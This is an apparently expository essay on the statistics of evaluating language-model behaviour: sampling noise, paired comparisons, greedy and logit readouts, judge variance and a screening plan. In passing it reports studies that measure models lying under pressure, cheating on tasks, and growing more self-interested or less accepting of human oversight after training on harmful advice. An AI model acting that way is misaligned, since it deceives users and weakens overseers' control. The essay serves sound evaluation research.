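Repeatability is most useful for finding errors and letting other researchers check a result, but it doesn't make an estimate more accurate. A hundred completions drawn with fixed seeds on perfectly repeatable software have as much sampling error as any other hundred, and rerunning them reproduces the same error.

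### Ten questions, ten seeds

Published evaluations differ in how they divide completions between prompts and repetitions, and this division determines what they can show. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) used ten prompts and ten repetitions of each. They trained models on documents about fictional characters with two traits, such as one who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then trained the models to show only one of the traits and tested whether the other appeared too.

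Another model wrote ten questions for each behaviour. The researchers sampled one reply to each question under each of ten random seeds, and a third model judged the 100 replies. The untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of replies from the two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, after both stages of training, and in none after either stage alone.

A hundred replies are enough to tell 23% from 0% on these questions, but too few to show that the trait is absent after one stage alone. When none of 100 replies shows the trait, the two-sided 95% confidence interval still extends up to 3.6%. Counting replies was a sensible readout even though the models are open, because a reply can discourage a friendship in any sentence and no single token position contains the answer.

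Hahm and colleagues report the standard deviation across seeds, which is easy to mistake for the uncertainty of the average. In one control test, the trait appeared in 9.0% of replies, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Each of the ten seeds covers ten questions, so its rate must be a multiple of 10%. Only one set of rates fits both figures: one seed at 40%, two at 20%, one at 10% and six at zero. The uncertainty of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of ten, or 4.3 points, so the result is much more precise than 13.7 would suggest.

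The spread across seeds also doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If three questions always trigger the trait and seven never do, every seed gives 30% and the standard deviation is zero. Ten new questions of the same kind could easily give 10% or 50%. Reducing that uncertainty requires more questions rather than more seeds.

In another test, the researchers partly addressed the choice of prompt by writing three system prompts that asked for the first trait and sampling 100 replies under each. The second trait appeared in 45% to 56% of replies, depending on the character, and in no replies from models that had not seen the documents. Two other models also re-judged the replies from the main experiment, with consistent results, so the large effects don't seem to depend on one judge.

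### A hundred people, few answers each

Survey simulations often spread their completions over many prompts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models descriptions of real survey respondents and asked for each person's answers. They used about 100 respondents per question, for a total of 993 person-question pairs from an American survey and 1,458 from an international one. One prompt format asked for a single answer, and another asked for the probability of each option.

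This design suits averages over people. It can show, for example, that the models' predictions on the international survey were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical predictions from the same demographic data. Without many repeated answers for each person, it can't show whether a model would give a different answer for the same described person if asked again.

A hundred answers are also a small sample for estimating a whole distribution. For a question with ten equally likely options, sampling error alone produces an average total variation distance of about 0.12, so a simulated distribution could look wrong even if the model's probabilities matched the survey exactly.

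The study's most striking result is that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks but up to roughly 67% in the simulated answers. Small samples exaggerate this kind of figure. Even if political views had no effect, the seven political groups would explain about 6% of the variation among 100 answers by chance. Chen and colleagues calculate the human figures from the full survey, where this bias is negligible. A simulated figure of 7% would therefore be weak evidence of stereotyping unless they corrected for the bias, but the bias is far too small to explain 67%.

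### Asking the model for its own rate

When an interface hides token probabilities, asking the model to state percentages takes the least computation of the remaining readouts. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared stated percentages with sampled behaviour in nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They tested 12 model configurations from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

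Each evaluation has many conditions, such as the exam subjects in the test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers drew several completions per condition to measure how often the behavior occurred, then asked the model to predict that rate. When the model saw only a description of the situation, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. The correlation rose to 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. With the same questions, predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28.

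Noise in the measured rates can produce a low correlation even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose the true rates are around 50% and vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten completions per condition, sampling adds a standard error of about 16 points, and a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.53. With 100 completions, it would reach 0.89.

Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling for every combination of model and evaluation and dropped the combinations that were too noisy or nearly constant. Relative to the ceiling, the median score was only 0.27 for predictions made with the exact questions and zero for those made from a description. Repeated predictions were also consistent with each other. Sampling too few completions therefore doesn't explain the poor match.

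The rates that models predicted from a description were also below the measured rates, by 19 percentage points on average and by 42 points in an evaluation of misuse under pressure. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every exam subject, so its predictions couldn't be used to rank the subjects.

Sampling the model on other prompts didn't solve the problem. The researchers had a model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured behaviour on those. The resulting rates correlated with those in the original tests at only 0.14 on average, another question gap. An exception was an evaluation of harmful actions by agents, where the correlation was 0.56.

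## Comparing two conditions: the statistics and the measured noise

Suppose a new system prompt raises the first-token figure for the employer question from 76% to 80%. That is only one question, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the prompt makes the model more permissive about workplace privacy has to ask many questions under both prompts and average the changes. The average depends on which questions the evaluator happened to choose and which answers the model happened to give. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source data noise and the second prediction noise. A deterministic readout can remove prediction noise but not data noise.

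### The variance of a paired difference

Call the old and new system prompts conditions A and B. In a paired comparison, both conditions use the same $n$ questions. Let $x_{A,i}$ and $x_{B,i}$ be the true rates of yes on question $i$. If the evaluator draws $K_A$ completions per question under A, the observed rate is $x_{A,i}$ plus a random error with variance $x_{A,i}(1-x_{A,i})/K_A$. The same holds for B. The observed change on each question is then the true change plus two independent errors, so their variances add up. Averaging over $n$ independently chosen questions gives Miller's formula:

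$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{d}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

The data noise, $\omega^2$, is the variance of the true changes across questions. The prediction noise for each condition, $\sigma_A^2$ or $\sigma_B^2$, is the average of $x(1-x)$ over the questions.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to exceed that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors.

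Suppose a comparison uses 50 questions and $\omega^2 = 0.02$, so the true change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 14 points. Each condition's prediction noise is 0.15, the value for a question that the model answers the same way 82% of the time.

| Completions per question, each condition | Completions in total | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
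| 1 | 100 | 8.0 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| exact probabilities | none | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |

The smallest detectable difference shrinks a lot with the first few extra completions and hardly at all with the last few thousand. With 50 questions, even exact probabilities can't detect a difference of three points, but with 200 questions they can detect one of 2.8 points. For a fixed number of completions, adding new questions works better than resampling the same ones. Asking 500 questions once under each condition takes 1,000 completions, the same as the second row, but can detect a difference of 7.1 points instead of 9. Resampling makes sense when good questions are scarce or expensive to write.

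Pairing matters even more in this example. Suppose the rates have a variance of 0.10 across questions under each condition. If A and B were tested on different questions, the first term in the formula would be 0.20 instead of 0.02, and the minimum detectable difference could not fall below 18 points, however many completions were sampled. When the variances are equal, pairing reduces the data noise by a fraction equal to the correlation between the two sets of rates, which is 0.9 here.

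In Miller's example, the correlation is 0.5 and rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. He reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half, so the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference should be 727, not the 969 he calculates.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that ignores the grouping. Safety tests often contain several wordings of each question, which also form a group. An evaluator should first average the scores across each question's wordings, then count each question once.

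### When the questions are fixed

Sometimes only the results on a fixed set of questions matter. Wang's examples include a driving theory test with published questions and a specific unsolved problem in mathematics. The same is true for a company whose software always sends the same 50 prompts. Data noise can then be ignored, because nobody wants to generalise to other questions. In the example, the minimum detectable difference becomes 6.9 points with ten completions and 3.1 with fifty. With exact probabilities, any difference larger than the rounding errors in the logits is real.

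Most evaluators want to generalise beyond the questions they test, and repeatability doesn't help them do that. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true/false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, each on a random set of questions. Either model's score would vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so the two-point gap is no evidence that the second model is better.

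Published intervals often reflect only the variation between repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals, which are based on repeated runs of those tasks, don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing includes variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs. The leaderboard's results therefore don't support most of its close rankings, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal.

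### How deterministic readouts distort a difference

Greedy decoding records only which answer is most probable. If a new system prompt raises the probability of a harmful choice from 0.30 to 0.45, the measured change is zero because the greedy answer is still the harmless one. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the greedy answer and is measured as a change of 100 percentage points.

These errors can partly cancel over many questions. Suppose the starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.85 and each rises by 0.15. The greedy answer then flips on about 18% of the questions, close to the true change of 15 points. But in most safety tests the probabilities of harmful answers cluster near zero, so no answers flip, as in the deleted-log example.

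Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily reduce noise. Miller considers true/false questions whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. Sampling one answer per question gives the same total, 1/12 from data noise and 1/6 from prediction noise, but averaging over more completions reduces the prediction noise. Ten completions per question lower the total to 0.10, while repeating the greedy run leaves it at 1/4.

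Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured how much the decoding method affects model rankings. On a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen2-7B scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and Yi-1.5-9B scored 82.9%. Over 128 sampled runs at temperature 1, Qwen averaged 72.0% and Yi 81.0%, a nine-point lead for Yi. On one problem, Qwen's greedy answer was correct despite nonsensical reasoning, and 89% of its sampled answers were wrong. These models are old, and lower temperatures would probably narrow the gap. Both scores are valid, but the greedy scores would be a poor guide for a company choosing a model to run at temperature 1.

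**Logit margins** have the opposite problem, because they can change a lot when behaviour barely changes. If the margin for a harmful label moves from −12 to −9, the label's probability rises twentyfold, but only from 0.0006% to 0.012%. A move of the same size, from −1.5 to 1.5, raises the probability from 18% to 82%.

An average margin can even move in the opposite direction from the average harmful rate. Suppose that nine questions out of ten go from −12 to −9 and the tenth goes from 2 to −2. The average margin rises by 2.3, suggesting a more harmful model. But the tenth question's harmful rate falls from 88% to 12%, so the average harmful rate falls by almost eight points. Margins can still show that something changed, but measuring how much the harmful rate changed requires averaging probabilities.

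Rescaling can reverse a difference on a single question. Suppose the label mass under the old system prompt is 0.90 and the harmful label has 10% of it. Under the new prompt, the label mass is 0.10 and the harmful label has 30% of it. The rescaled figures alone would show harm tripling, even though the harmful label's own probability fell from 9% to 3%.

That fall doesn't prove the model is safer, because the readout leaves out 90% of completions under the new prompt. If the labels determine the answer, the true harmful rate was between 9% and 19% under the old prompt and is between 3% and 93% under the new one, so only completions can show whether it rose or fell.

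When two conditions are compared, the error in the rescaled difference can be as large as the sum of the amounts by which their label masses fall short of 1. If label mass is 0.98 in both, the error can reach four percentage points, which matters in a comparison designed to detect a difference of five. The error cancels if the readout is off by the same amount in both conditions. But a change of system prompt or training may well change how replies begin, so the evaluator should check for this by comparing label mass between the two conditions.

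### How sampling distorts a difference

Sampled frequencies have no such bias, but a careless comparison can turn their noise into an apparent effect. Suppose an evaluator draws two batches of 100 completions from one unchanged model and compares the frequencies of five possible answers. The variance of the difference between two frequencies is twice that of one, so the bound from sampling theory becomes

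$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2(k-1)}{n}}$$

For $k = 5$ and $n = 100$, the expected total variation distance can be as high as 0.14, and it is about 0.11 if the answers are equally likely. A reported shift of 0.11 under a new system prompt might therefore be entirely sampling noise.

Averaging the distance over questions doesn't cancel the sampling noise, because a distance can't be negative. Over 50 questions with no real change, random increases and decreases in a single rate mostly cancel, but the average distance stays at about 0.11. The evaluator needs to know what distance chance alone would produce, and can estimate this by pooling the 200 completions for a question, repeatedly splitting them at random into two batches of 100, and counting how often the distance between the batches is at least as large as the observed one.

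Picking the best of many conditions creates another false effect. If ten system prompts have the same true rate and the evaluator draws ten completions for each of the 50 questions, the highest-scoring prompt will on average score 2.7 points above the mean. Messing calculated this effect for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, where Meta had privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4. A developer who submits 27 equally good versions and publishes the highest-scoring one gains about 45 points on the ranking's scale if a typical model has 163 votes, but only 10 if it has 3,464. The developer needs new votes to measure how good the chosen version is, because it was chosen for scoring well on the old ones.

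An evaluator who controls the random draws can also make the comparison less noisy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives both models the same source of randomness. In the simplest case, the probability of a yes is 0.60 under one condition and 0.65 under the other. The software draws one random number between 0 and 1 for both conditions and records a yes for each condition whose probability is above that number. The answers then differ only when the number falls between 0.60 and 0.65. Compared with independent draws, this cuts the variance of the difference from 0.47 to 0.05, so one coupled pair estimates the difference about as precisely as ten independent pairs.

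The paper finds that coupling can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models on standard tests. The reduction is probably smaller for long replies, because once two texts differ at one token, they can differ at every token after it. Customers of a commercial service usually can't couple the draws.

### How large the two kinds of noise are

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise was larger in most paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise, which is the random variation in each model's answers.

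HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what this is worth for typical models that solve about half the problems:

| Method | Smallest difference with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| paired and averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help little alone, because pairing can't reduce prediction noise and averaging can't reduce the data noise of an unpaired comparison. The figures are thresholds for significance, and a true difference equal to the threshold would reach significance only half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference would have to be about 16 points for the first figure and about 3 to 6 points for the last.

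The gain can be larger when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's score over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors on the same problems.

Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ when each model answers each of $n$ questions once and gets a share $p$ right. For two models near 70% on 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2.0 points and the minimum detectable difference 5.7 points. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so refusals or opinions may not follow the same pattern. He also didn't adjust for related questions.

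Changing the temperature shifts noise between prediction noise and data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This matches Miller's calculation. Lowering the temperature makes reruns agree more closely, but more of the noise is then data noise, which extra completions can't reduce.

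Evaluators have to separate data noise from prediction noise to measure either one. In the 50-question example with ten completions, the observed changes have a variance of 0.05, of which 0.03 is leftover prediction noise. An evaluator who attributed all 0.05 to data noise would wrongly conclude that more completions wouldn't help. Wang subtracts the leftover prediction noise. Without that correction, the estimate of data noise in one test with five answers per question was off by about 70%.

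Another common method is to run the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores. Wang shows that with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the resulting variance estimate is typically off by about 70%. Calculating the variance on each question and then averaging gives an error of about 3% from the same data.

### Noise from judges and wordings

Miller's formula leaves out variation from the judge that scores the replies and from the wording of the instructions. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these sources of variation.

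In the safety test, three language models judged 141 replies. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance, disagreements about particular replies for another 17%, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. With a single judge, more data can make the confidence interval more misleading, because it shrinks around that judge's opinion. When Messing scored 2,000 Chatbot Arena matches with one judge and one wording, nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all his judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

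This problem affects a comparison between two conditions less. If one judge scores both conditions and is equally strict with both, its strictness cancels in the difference. But the difference can be biased if the judge treats the conditions differently. For instance, if a new system prompt makes the model's refusals more polite, a judge that mistakes polite refusals for compliance will report an increase in harm. Messing's analysis doesn't estimate this interaction between the tested model and the judge, so his figure of 53% to 70% can't be applied directly to a difference.

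Multiple-choice tests don't use a judge, and most of their noise came from the choice of questions. On MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. But Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter, because many replies hit the length limit. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 3% to 70%. If many replies hit the limit in only one of two conditions, the measured difference mostly reflects the limit.

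### An unchanged model compared with itself

The formulas rely on assumptions about independence, which an evaluator can test by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, even if the judge is biased. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) ran this test on 220 prompts and found a difference of −0.05 on the judge's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

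In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applied the same method to safety. He trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether the models had become more self-interested, less willing to accept human oversight or more willing to help with harmful requests. The self-interest and oversight tests each had 30 questions in six wordings, and the harmful-request test had 35 requests. Each version of each model answered every question and request twice.

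In the self-interest test, the signed difference between the two samples averaged 0.6 points across 40 versions, and its typical size was about 3 points. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for self-interest, 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. The total was 3 in 120, where 6 would be expected by chance. The intervals are therefore not too narrow for this kind of noise, and they may be slightly too wide.

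The check covers only what varied between the two samples. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its self-interest results differed by up to about 3 points. He measured some trained versions on different servers from the version he compared them with, so differences of up to about 3 points in those comparisons are not reliable evidence of a change. Running both conditions on the same server avoids this problem.

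The test can detect only fairly large changes in some conditions:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful training against none | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful training against none | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama, harmless training against the original | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

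The figures are minimum detectable differences. Qwen with reasoning gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, which limits random variation. The test of harmful requests is the least sensitive of the three because it has only 35 questions, each with one wording.

Comparing rates of rare behaviour requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

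Kaplan's judge added little noise. Rescoring the same replies changed 1.5% of the labels, and the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance in the comparisons he analysed. This is compatible with Messing's result, because Kaplan measured how consistently one judge scores the same replies, while Messing measured how much different judges disagree.

He concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Miller's formula suggests that more questions would often help more than extra completions, too. In one comparison of Qwen without reasoning, random draws accounted for 82% of the variance between single replies, and real differences between questions for only 15%. But Kaplan had 12 pairs of replies per question, which reduces the part from random draws to about a twelfth. Differences between questions then account for roughly two thirds of the remaining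 variance.

A judge that makes the same errors under both conditions can still distort the difference between them. A separate classifier for medical advice labelled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful. If it misses the same share under both conditions and never flags a safe answer, it will measure a true difference of 20 points as about 15.

When a comparison finds no significant difference, Kaplan reports the largest change consistent with the data. Training on 75% harmful answers changed Qwen's self-interest score by −1.2 points with reasoning on, and the 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero, which supports a claim that little changed. Training on 25% harmful answers changed the score by −4.7 points with reasoning off. This change wasn't significant either, but its interval extends to −9.2, so it doesn't support the same claim.

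Even that claim holds only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same model trained on 75% harmful answers scored 30 points lower than the version trained on correct advice. The difference between two training conditions can depend almost entirely on a setting they share. This matters for the choice of readout because, if a service returns token probabilities only with reasoning off, an evaluator could use them to measure the 30-point difference but not the 1.2-point difference with reasoning on.

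### A plan for screening and confirming

Suppose an evaluator runs an open model and wants to know whether a new system prompt makes it choose harmful options more often. The evaluator has 400 independent questions with labelled options, and users get the model at temperature 1 without reasoning. Before looking at the results, the evaluator decides that a change of five points would matter and writes down the steps below.

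The evaluator first reads the label probabilities for every question under both prompts and in two option orders, which takes 1,600 short runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found this kind of readout sensitive enough to detect one step of additional training from the probabilities of a single output token. But that method detects only that a model has changed, not whether it has become more harmful, so the evaluator records the harmful label's own probability, its rescaled share and the label mass for each question. Suppose the rescaled share rises by 6.0 points on average.

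Next, the evaluator picks 50 of the 400 questions at random and draws 50 completions for each under both prompts, 5,000 in total. The random choice matters, because completions drawn only where the probabilities moved couldn't reveal changes that the probabilities missed. Let $D_i$ be the change in the token readout on question $i$ and $S_i$ the change in the sampled rate. The combined estimate is

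$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{400}\sum_{\text{all } i} D_i + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{\text{sampled } i} (S_i - D_i)$$

The second term measures the readout's average error and removes it, so the estimate is unbiased even if the token probabilities are wrong. If the sampled changes are 1.5 points smaller than the readout's on average, the estimate is 4.5 points.

With the earlier noise figures and a variance of 0.005 for the readout's error across questions, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 7.7 points, so the harmful rate has probably risen, but the evaluator can't yet say whether it rose by more than five points. The completions alone would give a standard error of 2.3 points, and matching the combined estimate with them would take 96 questions and 9,600 completions. If the readout's error varied as much as the true changes do, the combined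 estimate would be slightly worse than the completions alone. The evaluator can run a small pilot to find out which case applies before committing to a method.

The evaluator can also use the screen to choose questions for a closer look, for example the 30 with the largest changes in the harmful label's probability or with low label mass, and then draw new completions for each. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% on one question takes 73 completions per prompt. But across 30 questions, the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two false alarms even if nothing had changed. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold and 147 completions per prompt.

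Some changes are too small to confirm this way. If the label's probability rises from 0.0006% to 0.012%, the evaluator would need about 24,000 completions under the new prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful choice. The evaluator can still report the change in the label's probability, but shouldn't present it as a measured change in behaviour.

If users get the model with reasoning on, the evaluator should also turn reasoning on when sampling completions to confirm a change flagged by the screen. For Kaplan's model trained on 75% harmful answers, a screen with reasoning off would probably have flagged a change that completions with reasoning on would not have confirmed. When the results differ like this, the evaluator should report both with their settings, since an operator might later turn reasoning off to save money.
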